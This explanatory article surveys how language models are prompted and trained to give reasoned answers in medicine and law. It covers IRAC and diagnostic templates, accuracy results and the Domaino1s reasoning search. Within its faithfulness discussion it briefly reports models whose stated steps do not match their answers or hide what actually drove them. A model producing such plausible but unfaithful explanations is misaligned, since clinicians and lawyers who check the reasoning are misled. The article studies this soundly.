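# Guiding language models to explain their answers in medicine and law

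## What an explained answer is in medicine and law

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People ask such programs medical and legal questions, such as what could cause a chest pain or whether it is too late to sue over a contract. The program can return a bare answer, such as the name of a disease. Developers and users can also steer it towards an explained answer, which adds the facts, rules and steps offered in its support, often in the layout that a doctor or lawyer would use. A doctor can then check the reasons against the patient instead of having to accept or reject the diagnosis without them. Whether the reasons are good enough for this depends on several separate matters that writers on the subject often treat as one.

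### How a language model writes an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model learns to predict during pre-training, when developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to improve its predictions. It does not consult law reports or medical textbooks when it answers, unless developers attach a search tool that does. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), therefore warns judges in England and Wales that a public chatbot returns the most likely combination of words, which need not be the most accurate answer. It adds that the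 models' account of the law often relies on American and historic material.

The easiest way to change what a model writes is to change the prompt, the text it receives. A prompt can hold a question, a patient's record, a few worked examples, or an instruction to list the possible diseases before choosing one. Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights, but fine-tuning does. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as clinical questions with answers written by doctors, and the model then tends to write in the same way without being told to. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from a check against a known right answer or from people's preferences. *Critique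 of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, describes how preferences become scores. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a small network learns to predict their rankings, and that network then supplies the reward.

A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps that a language model writes before or with its answer. A user can ask for one ("think step by step"), and developers now train many models to write one without being asked. Steps written before the answer can affect it because the model predicts each new word from the text before it, including those steps.

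The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One system immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line, arguing that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A system trained to reason in steps first listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, then settled on the coffee bean. Both systems gave reasons, but the first system's answer was wrong. The second system's reasoning was also flawed, because it dropped the pencil and the candle just after stating that they "seem to fit well", which doesn't justify dropping them.

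### How doctors and lawyers set out reasons

To reach a diagnosis, doctors list the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, called a differential diagnosis, and narrow the list using the evidence for and against each disease. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which the doctor forms hypotheses from the first findings, works out what each would predict or which test would distinguish them, and then combines the evidence to choose the most probable one.

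A woman of 58 becomes suddenly breathless ten days after a hip operation, with a sharp pain when she breathes in. Her doctor's list of possible causes might include a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia, a collapsed lung and a heart attack. She has no fever or cough and her chest X-ray is clear, which counts against pneumonia and a collapsed lung. Her heart tracing and blood tests show no sign of a heart attack. One calf is swollen, and recent surgery makes clots more likely. A clot in the lung is now the most likely cause, so the doctor orders the scan that can confirm it or rule it out. Until the scan comes back, the conclusion is only probable, however good the reasoning.

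Lawyers have a layout of their own, IRAC, which stands for issue, rule, application and conclusion. Suppose that a bakery in Leeds buys an oven under a simple contract, that is, one not made by deed. On 3 March 2018 the seller delivers an oven with faulty wiring, in breach of the contract. The seller does not know of the fault and hides nothing. An inspector finds it in June 2024, and the bakery sues on 10 March 2025, seven years after the breach. In IRAC form, a lawyer's analysis might run:

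- Issue: is the bakery's claim out of time?
- Rule: under section 5 of the *Limitation Act 1980*, nobody may bring an action on a simple contract more than six years after the cause of action accrued. In contract it accrues at the breach, whether or not the buyer knows of it.
- Application: the breach took place on 3 March 2018, so the six years ended in March 2024. The bakery sued a year later, and nothing in the facts extends the period.
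- Conclusion: the claim is out of time.

The second sentence of the rule is more important than it seems. In *The Value of IRAC*, a 1995 collection of essays by law teachers in The Second Draft, Mary Beth Beazley puts the syllogism about Socrates in IRAC form (all human beings are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal) and asks students for the missing link, which is that men are human beings. Readers supply that link easily, but they can't be expected to supply one when the concepts are less familiar. A reader who does not know when a cause of action accrues cannot get from "six years" to "March 2024".

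Law teachers disagree about how useful the layout is. In the same collection, Jane Kent Gionfriddo objects that it hides the real work. In her example, a group of cases about bystanders who witness an injury, the courts repeat a standard about "where, when and how" the injury enters the bystander's consciousness. Quoting that standard under the heading "rule" doesn't explain any of the outcomes, so the student has to work out from the decisions why some situations met it and others did not. Consistent with her objection, Mitchell Hamline's law school handout *IRAC* (2021) recommends plain IRAC for examinations with many issues that settled rules largely resolve, and a more developed version for office memoranda. The oven dispute is like the examination issues. Touro Law's *Learning to Work With IRAC* calls the method a scaffold that never makes up for missing knowledge or analysis. The same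 caution applies to language models, which, like students, can easily fill the four headings with text that lacks both.

### Correct, sound, plausible, faithful

An answer is correct if it matches the law or the patient's actual condition. An explanation is sound if its facts are true, its rules apply to the case and its steps support the conclusion. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is sound. It is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the model's answer.

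A sound explanation needs true premises as well as valid logic. In *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate deduction with the rule that high fever indicates infection, and conclude that a patient with a temperature of 39°C has an infection. The conclusion follows from the rule, but the explanation is unsound because the rule is false as a general statement. Drug reactions and some cancers also cause fever.

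The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations predates today's chatbots. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two, and Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to language models' explanations of their own answers. The oven case shows how an explanation can have one property without the other. Because the case is invented, the causes given for each answer in the second column of the table are stipulated.

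| What the model writes | What produced the answer | Correct? | Sound? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of time: six years from the breach ended in March 2024 | The six-year rule and the two dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Out of time: the same explanation, word for word | The user's remark that the claim is "surely too late" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Out of time: a buyer has four years from delivery | The four-year limit that most American states apply to sales of goods | Yes | No | Yes, to many lay readers | Yes |
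| In time: six years run from the inspector's discovery in June 2024 | That mistaken rule about discovery | No | No | Yes, to many lay readers | Yes |
| Out of time: the six years ended before anyone found the fault | The six-year rule and the two dates | Yes | Yes | No, to a reader sure that time cannot run before discovery | Yes |
| In time, after steps showing that the six years ended in March 2024 | Something other than the steps | No | No | No | No |

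The first two answers are the same text, so even a careful reader cannot tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude more generally that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers have to infer faithfulness from tests, for instance by changing the question and checking how the steps and the answer change. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes all such tests as proxies that rest on differing assumptions. The difference between the two answers still matters in practice. If the next client sues after five years and remarks that it is surely too late, a model that follows the remark will reject a valid claim, and may well give a confident explanation.

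The four-year answer is right by luck, and it would also fail the second client, but an examiner who marked only conclusions would give it full credit. It reads well enough, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists text that is persuasive on the surface but wrong in substance among the signs that a litigant has used a chatbot. The explanation is still faithful, which is useful because an English lawyer who reads it can see at once which rule is wrong.

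*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires a faithful explanation to follow correct reasoning as well as reflect the model's decision process. An accurate report of a bad rule would not count as faithful under this definition, which offers no other term for it. That is a good reason to keep soundness and faithfulness separate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "faithful" is also used to mean only that the output agrees with what the user supplied. An explanation that accurately repeats every date in the bakery's file could be faithful in that sense alone.

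*Critique of impure reason* reports real examples of the failure in the last row. Clinicians found answers to medical examination questions in which a reasoning model's steps supported one option but the model selected another.

A sound explanation guarantees a correct answer in the oven case, where the rule is settled and the dates are undisputed, but not in diagnosis. The reasoning about the breathless woman could be sound on the evidence available that evening, and the scan could still show no clot. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, since a chain of thought may include the main influence on an answer and omit a minor one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, so it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

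There is some reason to expect explanations to be stronger in plausibility than in the other properties. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to training. Models learn from human writing and then from human preferences, and both push them towards text that resembles good human reasoning. A person ranking two explanations of the oven case can reward the one that reads better but cannot see what produced either.

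### The argument for explained answers

The case for asking models to explain themselves in medicine and law rests on four premises:

1. Guiding a model to reason in steps improves its answers and the steps themselves.
2. Experts can tell good explanations from bad ones.
3. The steps reflect what produced the answer.
4. Readers who see the steps make better decisions.

Advocates seldom list these premises separately. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues combines the first and third in one sentence, stating that a chain of thought can both improve accuracy and indicate how the model arrived at its answer. *Critique of impure reason* argues that displayed reasoning leads to clinicians' trust, trust to wider use, and wider use to better outcomes for patients. Advocates tend to assume the third premise in particular without arguing for it. Barez and colleagues estimated that 16 of 42 recent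 medical papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way of seeing how a model works, as does one of four legal papers, though four is too few to say much about law.

Each premise is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true. The first has two parts, and only one might hold. For example, a developer might find that step-by-step prompts raise the share of right answers about time limits, but that the model still cites the four-year rule. The second could be false, however good the steps are, if competent doctors graded the same differential diagnosis differently, or if lawyers accepted a fluent misstatement of a rule outside their own field. The third could be false even if every explanation were sound and every expert said so, as the two identical answers about the oven show. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant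 will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, especially if the law requires the judge to give reasons.

The fourth premise, which is about the reader's decision, can be false even when the explanation is sound and faithful. A hurried solicitor may skip the steps. Another may read them and become more confident in the answer whether it is right or wrong, which leads to overreliance, or accepting a model's advice when it is mistaken.

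Readers could also benefit from explanations that misdescribe how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly led to each answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones, and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

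## Prompts that follow a doctor's or lawyer's reasoning

The easiest way to test whether guidance improves a model's answers and steps is to change only the prompt. Since 2022, researchers have written prompts that tell a model to follow IRAC, a syllogism or a differential diagnosis. These templates change the layout of the answer quite reliably. Their effect on accuracy is smaller and less consistent, and in several medical evaluations, asking for steps made the answers worse.

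### Legal templates

Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2022), in *Legal Prompting*, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, true-or-false questions from the Japanese bar exam, taken from COLIEE, an annual competition for legal software. Each question supplies the relevant articles of the civil code and a statement, and the model has to decide whether the articles make the statement true. The best prompts named the steps of a lawyer's analysis in order. The prompt for IRAC, for example, included the line "Approach: Issue, rule, application, conclusion." These prompts raised the best result on the 2021 questions from 57 to 66 correct answers out of 81.

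IRAC's advantage did not hold up well when Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2023) repeated the tests with the newer GPT-3.5 in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks*. On the 2021 questions, a plain prompt got 58 right, "Let's think step by step" got 59 and IRAC got 61. Adding the word "following" to a plain prompt had gained the older model two questions, so a lead of three is weak evidence for IRAC. On the 109 questions from 2022, IRAC got 77 right, the step-by-step prompt got 82, and a prompt with eight worked examples from past exams got 86. Worked examples have remained popular, and *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026) reports that the previous year's winning team relied mainly on them.

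In *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, Jiang and Yang (2023) asked GPT-3 to name the crime in Chinese criminal cases. They explained in the prompt that in a legal syllogism the major premise is the law, the minor premise is the facts and the conclusion is the judgment. In one case, A kicked B to the ground and took B's phone by coercion. When prompted only to think step by step, the model treated the kick and the taking as separate acts and answered theft and assault. With the syllogism prompt, it first wrote down the law of robbery, matched both acts to it and answered robbery.

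Over 800 cases, the model scored 68.5% with the syllogism prompt, 64.5% with the plain prompt and 58.8% with the step-by-step prompt. Jiang and Yang limited these cases to eight common charges on which the model already did well. On the full range of charges, it had scored only about 30%. The template includes a step for stating the law, but the model supplies the law from memory and can get it wrong. In one answer it wrote that negligently causing serious injury constitutes intentional injury, and in another it cited Article 266 for robbery instead of Article 263.

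Many legal rules have several conditions joined by "and" and "or", but IRAC puts these conditions under a single heading. In *Chain of Logic*, Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024) wrote a six-step prompt that separates them. The model labels the rule, facts and issue, splits the rule into elements, and writes a logical formula that connects them. It then answers a separate question about each element, puts the answers into the formula and works out the result.

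In one example, the question is whether an Oregon court can hear a claim over a car crash in Oregon against Dustin, who lives in Arizona and repairs computers in several states. The court has jurisdiction if the defendant is domiciled in the state (A), or if he has sufficient contacts with it (B) and the claim arises out of those contacts (C), which gives the formula "A or (B and C)". Using this template, GPT-3.5 answered that A was false and that B and C were true, so the court has jurisdiction. Under an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, the same model found no jurisdiction because the crash had nothing to do with the repair business. Both conclusions are consistent with the formula, and the two answers differ only on C. The template makes that difference easy to see, but the model's only reason for C was that the crash happened in Oregon, and a lawyer would still have to decide whether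 that is enough.

Servantez and colleagues tested the prompts on three rules from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Plain | IRAC | Syllogism | Chain of thought, one example | Chain of Logic, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.3 | 57.2 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 74.2 | 65.3 | 58.4 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
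| Mistral (7B) | 60.8 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 63.1 |

Chain of Logic scored highest on every model, though by less than half a point on Llama and Mistral. Its prompt included a worked example about a different rule, which the IRAC and syllogism prompts lacked. The example alone can't explain the gain, since the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt also had one and scored lower than the plain prompt on all four models. The IRAC line lowered GPT-3.5's score by 19 points and barely changed GPT-4's.

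IRAC prompts make little difference to newer models either. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared plain and IRAC prompts on 264 Japanese bar questions with four open models. IRAC raised the average by about one point on the two smallest models and lowered it by half a point or less on the others. Debate between three copies of a model, each with its own expert persona, had larger effects. When the copies voted after the debate, Qwen3-8B rose from 81.6% to 89.4%, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 71.9% to 68.5%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to weak copies endorsing each other's mistakes. Debate also takes many more runs of the model than a one-line template.

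### One question with and without IRAC

Article 9 of the Japanese Civil Code makes juridical acts (acts with legal effect, such as contracts) by an adult under guardianship voidable, except for the purchase of daily necessities and other acts of day-to-day life. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an exam statement that the guardian may cancel the adult's purchase of daily necessities if it was made without the guardian's consent.

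A plain prompt asks whether the statement is true or false, and a model can return the single word "false", which is correct. With the IRAC line added, a good answer would run:

- Issue: may the guardian cancel a purchase of daily necessities to which the guardian did not consent?
- Rule: under Article 9 the acts of an adult under guardianship are voidable, except the purchase of daily necessities and other acts of day-to-day life.
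- Application: the person bought daily necessities, so the exception covers the purchase. The exception does not depend on consent.
- Conclusion: the guardian may not cancel, and the statement is false.

The reader can now see that the exception determines the answer, and can check the exception against the article. If the model had answered "true", the reader could check whether the exception was missing from the rule.

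The article comes from the competition rather than the template, though software can also retrieve statutes automatically. Yu and colleagues report that an earlier system built on GPT-3 scored below chance without the article. The template also does not explain what the article's words mean. If the person had bought a large television on credit, the headings would be the same, but Article 9 does not specify whether a television is a daily necessity. A lawyer would look for decided cases, whereas a model may assert an answer under "application" without support.

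The template also can't ensure that the conclusion follows from the application. Yu and colleagues print a GPT-3.5 answer about set-off, the cancelling of one debt against another. Under Article 509, someone who owes compensation for injuring a person generally may not set it off against money that the injured person owes them, and the exam statement said the same. GPT-3.5 answered "False", then applied the rule to the facts and concluded that the set-off was not allowed, which makes the statement true. The model wrote its verdict first, so the steps that followed could not have influenced it. *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (2023) objects that the 2022 study counted only right and wrong conclusions, which leaves faults of this kind unrecorded.

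People who can name the parts of a legal argument may still disagree about how they connect. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) had two law students mark up the same ten tax judgments. The students agreed fairly well on which passages stated rules or conclusions, but much less on which passages directly supported which others.

### Diagnostic templates

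*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with four modelled on doctors' reasoning. One asked for a differential diagnosis, one for the diseases associated with the findings, and one for the underlying physiology. The fourth asked for Bayesian reasoning, in which the doctor starts from how common a disease is and revises its probability with each finding.

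Every prompt included two worked examples. In the first, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless after hip surgery and has petechiae, tiny spots of bleeding under the skin. The differential diagnosis version lists six possible causes and uses the petechiae to arrive at fat embolism, in which fat from the bone blocks blood vessels. The Bayesian version starts with a 0.05% probability of fat embolism and raises it to 5% for the petechiae, 10% for her confusion and 60% for the recent surgery.

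Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a disease by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a finding occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Raising the probability from 0.05% to 5% requires a ratio of about 105, but the example neither gives nor justifies one, so it shows the model what a calculation looks like without carrying one out. The second Bayesian example raises the probability of Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart, but then mistakenly gives the final figure of 55% for a heart attack.

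On 518 free-text questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5 got 46% right with the ordinary chain of thought, 38% with the differential diagnosis prompt and 31% without reasoning steps. GPT-4 got 76% with the ordinary chain of thought, 78% with the differential diagnosis prompt and 72% with the Bayesian prompt. Chance could explain the difference between the first two. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, accuracy was 34% with the differential diagnosis prompt and 38% with the ordinary chain of thought, a difference that chance could also explain. Other templates may do better on other tasks. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* reports a gain on radiology quiz cases.

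Savage and colleagues value the layout mainly because it lets a doctor check the reasoning. In a sample of 100 GPT-4 explanations, 65% of those for wrong answers contained false logic, compared with 18% of those for right answers. False logic is therefore a useful warning sign, but about a third of the explanations for wrong answers contained none. They also acknowledge that GPT-4 may have reached the diagnosis in some other way and then written its reasoning to fit the layout.

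### Freedom of expression at the European Court of Human Rights

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) graded the reasoning steps as well as the answers. They used a much more recent model, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They gave the model the facts of a case, the relevant domestic law and a list of the precedents the European Court of Human Rights had cited. The model had to predict whether the state had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, and give its reasons.

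The analysis has four steps. The first is whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, and the second is whether the interference had a basis in law. The third is whether it pursued an aim that Article 10 recognises, such as public safety, and the fourth is whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Raina and colleagues compared three prompts:

- The plain prompt asked for reasoning in titled paragraphs but gave no method.
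- The expert prompt set out the four steps, with instructions on when to stop.
- The guide prompt gave the model the Court's official guide to Article 10 and asked it to extract a method, which a second prompt told it to apply.

The dataset contains 30 cases published from April 2025 onwards. Three senior law students graded answers on 22 of them, comparing each answer with the Court's own assessment. They saw answers from two prompts side by side and graded 20 answers from each prompt in total. They noted whether each step was present and scored how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing.

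| Result | Plain | Expert | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps present | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Comprehensiveness, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.45 | 4.22 |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 3.87 | 4.38 | 4.10 |
| Correct predictions | 82% | 77% | 77% |

The expert prompt improved the written analysis but not the predictions. The plain prompt produced only one more correct prediction, and a program that always answered "violation" would also have scored 77%. Across the 60 graded answers, comprehensiveness was almost uncorrelated with a correct prediction (r = 0.08). GPT-5.4 could evidently apply the four steps without the expert prompt. The expert prompt mostly made it cover them more fully and stopped it from skipping lawfulness, which was missing from about a tenth of the plain answers.

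With 22 cases, most of them violations, the study could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy. About half of the dataset also predates the model's training cutoff. As printed, the fourth step of the expert prompt reverses Article 10 by instructing the model to predict a violation if the interference can be defended as necessary, and no violation if it cannot. A model that followed this step would probably have got most of the cases wrong, so GPT-5.4 presumably applied the actual law instead. The error still makes the comparison of predictions harder to trust.

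Answers with fairly high grades could also contain serious faults. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's family had posted to him. Under the expert prompt, the model wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding of unlawfulness. It then continued to the later steps, although a firm finding that the measure had no basis in law should have ended the analysis. It also gave weight to a lower court's view, which the Turkish Constitutional Court had overturned. On necessity, it missed the practical point, accepted by the European Court of Human Rights, that prison staff can't reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages.

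### When asking for steps lowers accuracy

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from patient records, case reports and online consultations, and the tasks included classifying diseases, extracting events, answering questions and writing summaries. Each model did every task under two prompts, one for the answer alone and one for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer.

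When asked to reason in steps, 82 of the 95 models did worse. GPT-4o's average task score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models tended to lose more, and the 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points.

Wu and colleagues propose that errors accumulate in long reasoning and that the reasoning drifts away from the record. The loss of accuracy grew with the length of the steps, even when they compared it with direct answers to the same items, and shrank when the steps mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's record. Wrong answers also tended to follow steps full of numbers and laboratory abbreviations, and expert reviewers found past illnesses treated as current ones. These are correlations, so shorter steps would not necessarily restore accuracy. Many of the tasks also consist of finding what a record states, which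 requires less reasoning than a differential diagnosis.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, found a larger drop in accuracy in MedGemma, Google's medical model. A small version answered 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It got 47.6% right when the prompt asked for just a letter and 41.9% when the prompt asked for steps, a fall of 5.7 percentage points. Asking for steps corrected 512 wrong answers but introduced errors in 750 that had been right. In one case the model recognised organophosphate poisoning and named the antidote, atropine, but then chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

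Part of this fall may come from how the test software read the answers. It cut each answer off at 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and took the first valid letter as the model's choice. One printed answer stops partway through option B, and the software scored it as A, tuberculosis, which the model had just described as rare in children. An answer that discusses the options in order names A first, so the software could score it as A whatever the model concluded. In all three spoiled answers that Sadanandan and Behzadan print with their options, the wrong choice is A. They reply that only about 2% of the step-by-step answers were unreadable, but that figure would not include answers misread as A. Wu and colleagues recorded a smaller loss of 2.6 points for a larger MedGemma.

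### Models already trained to reason

Some models write a chain of thought without being asked. A direct prompt does not remove this reasoning, and a step-by-step instruction is a request for more of it in the visible answer. Most of the reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested still lost accuracy when given this instruction. DeepSeek-R1 fell by 2.1 points and HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, fell by 2.9.

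They ran six sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a reasoning mode both on and off. With the mode on, the instruction lowered the score at every size, by 1.5 to 6.6 points, and each time it did slightly worse than with the mode off. The reasoning mode itself helped, raising the 8-billion-parameter version's score from 33.9 to 40.0 under the direct prompt. The harm in these models therefore seems to come from the extra instruction rather than from reasoning.

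All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite work by Meincke and colleagues, who argue that the gains from step-by-step prompts have shrunk in newer models and can turn into losses on some tasks. In the human rights cases, GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens for hidden reasoning, depending on the prompt, before it wrote its analysis. With the expert template, it made at most one fewer correct prediction out of 22 and gave the graders a fuller and more concise analysis. For a model like this, a template is probably more useful for specifying what the reader should receive than for improving accuracy.

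## Training on worked reasoning and searching for better steps

Instead of relying on users to put a template in every prompt, developers can fine-tune a model on questions paired with an answer and a reasoning trace, a worked chain of steps. Doctors and lawyers rarely have time to write thousands of traces, so researchers usually have a stronger language model write them. The trained model can then write several versions of a step, and software can keep one. Chu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Domaino1s*, combined training on traces with this selection of steps for law and finance.

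### How Chu and colleagues trained the model

They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model from Alibaba, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 2,000 traces for each field. Each legal trace has four steps:

- Summary: the key points of the question and what the analysis has to settle.
- Reasoning: the argument, step by step.
- Evidence: the passages that support the argument, and a check that it holds.
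- Conclusion: the answer.

The financial task is to predict, from five days of tweets about a company, whether its share price will rise or fall on the next trading day. The reasoning traces for this task have ten steps. They start with a summary of the facts, cover topics such as valuation, investor sentiment and risks, and end with the overall impact.

GPT-4o marked every step with a label. Chu and colleagues deleted the labels before training because they wanted the model to decide which steps to take and to keep its general abilities. A model trained on labelled traces would probably learn to print the same headings for every question. Chu and colleagues report no comparison with such a model, so the effect of deleting the labels is unknown. In one answer about a stock, which they print in full, the model still covers all ten topics in the original order, including a paragraph on share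 buybacks with nothing to report.

One legal example shows what the training is meant to achieve. Facebook's terms let consumers sue in the country where they live but send all other claims to California. The question is whether a user who lives in Canada can sue there. Qwen2.5 without this training gave the rule for consumers but classed Canadian residents as non-consumers and answered no. Domaino1s answered yes, on the grounds that the user is probably a consumer and the California clause therefore does not apply. Its explanation also included the claim that Canadian consumer law generally allows such suits, but cited no authority, so a lawyer would have to check it.

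### Searching for a better step

A model that writes a single chain of steps can make an early error that spoils everything after it. Chu and colleagues therefore added a search, which uses a measure called perplexity to decide when a step needs another try. For a step of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token it wrote, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If every probability is 1, the perplexity is also 1, its lowest possible value, and it rises as the probabilities fall.

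If a step's perplexity is below a set threshold, the software keeps the step and the model moves on. Otherwise, the model writes the step again, up to a limit of K versions. If none gets below the threshold, the software keeps the version with the lowest perplexity. Chu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.1 and a K of 2 for their main results.

Suppose a step has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80. Their product is 0.684, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.684, or about 1.135. That is above 1.1, so the model writes the step again. If the new version's probabilities are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.92, its perplexity is about 1.064 and the software keeps it. With K set to 2, the software would still have kept the second version if it had scored 1.12, because that is lower than the first version's 1.135.

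Perplexity measures how confident the model was in its wording, not whether the step is true. A model that has learned the wrong limitation rule could write, with a perplexity close to 1, that six years run from the discovery of the fault, and the search would keep the step. The search might reject an accurate step because its wording is unusual. Averaging over the tokens can also hide a low probability on the one that matters. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the last, say the year of the breach, has a probability of 0.30, the step's perplexity is only about 1.02.

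Chu and colleagues compared their search method with three others on Scalr, a LegalBench test in which the model picks the court holding that answers a legal question. Each method could consider up to three versions.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Nothing | 86.7% | 8 |
| Best-of-N | Whole answers | 87.6% | 40 |
| Sentence-level beam search | Versions of every sentence | 84.9% | 334 |
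| Stage-level beam search | Versions of every step | 88.4% | 134 |
| Chu and colleagues, threshold 1.1 | Versions of uncertain steps | 89.1% | 15 |
| Chu and colleagues, threshold 1.0 | Versions of every step | 89.5% | 51 |

Their search was slightly more accurate than the others and much faster. In the other methods, the model judges its own candidates, which takes extra time, whereas the software can calculate perplexity from probabilities it already has. This probably explains most of the difference between 134 seconds for stage-level search and 51 seconds for their search at a threshold of 1.0. Perplexity is never below 1, so at that threshold the model rewrites every step, as it does in stage-level search. Raising the threshold to 1.1 reduced the time to 15 seconds because the model no longer rewrote steps to which it had assigned high probability. However, the search was only about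 2.5 points more accurate than a single chain, and the comparison covers just one test.

### Results in law and finance

Chu and colleagues tested Domaino1s on nine LegalBench datasets, with 35,053 questions in total. LegalBench as a whole has 89,485, according to *Thomson* (2026). Fine-tuning raised the base model's average accuracy from 73.86% to 77.09%, and the search raised it further to 78.33%.

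The base model's answers averaged 1.3 words, usually a bare "yes" or "no", so part of the gain could come from writing any steps at all. Longer answers alone are not enough, however. OpenO1-Qwen, a model of the same size built for long reasoning, wrote about 266 words per answer and scored 73.78%. The gain could also come from familiarity with the questions, since GPT-4o wrote its traces for training questions of the same kinds as the test questions. Increasing the number of legal traces from 2,000 to 10,000 raised the average only to 78.90%, which fits Chu and colleagues' view that the traces draw out reasoning the model is already capable of and teach it little new law.

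In finance, Domaino1s predicted 51.98% of 7,866 share price movements correctly, compared with 51.18% for the base model, and both figures are close to chance. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.021. One printed answer concerns Apple in the autumn of 2022. The tweets report a broker's downgrade, cuts to iPhone production and a new low for the shares, and most of the model's ten steps are negative. In the last step, the model nevertheless wrote that the outlook "appears tilted towards a positive outlook", and the answer counted as correct because the price rose. GPT-4o gave Domaino1s's stock explanations a high average mark on PROOF-Score, a measure that Chu and colleagues designed. An investor could easily mistake such explanations for evidence that the model can forecast prices.

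Chu and colleagues also removed essential information from 500 legal questions to see whether Domaino1s would answer anyway. One question asks whether Microsoft sometimes enables schools to monitor students' activities on its services, but leaves out Microsoft's policy. Law-Chat, an earlier legal model, wrongly answered that Microsoft does not allow this. Domaino1s wrote that it could not verify the policy and declined to answer. On the altered questions, Domaino1s scored 3.6% and Law-Chat scored 26.2%.

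A lower score is better here, because nobody could answer the questions from the text supplied. Guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, so a score of 3.6% suggests that Domaino1s usually gave neither answer. Chu and colleagues give no score for the base model, which may have answered yes or no just as rarely before training. The examples they print also omit the contract or the facts entirely. A missing date in an otherwise complete file would be harder to notice and is probably a more common problem in a lawyer's work.

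### Medical traces from a verifier and a knowledge graph

Chu and colleagues do not describe checking whether GPT-4o's traces reached the right answers. A month earlier, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) had built such a check into their medical traces in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. They took 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions, dropped the easy and ambiguous ones, and turned the rest into open-ended questions, whose answers are harder to guess. This left about 40,000 questions, each with one correct answer.

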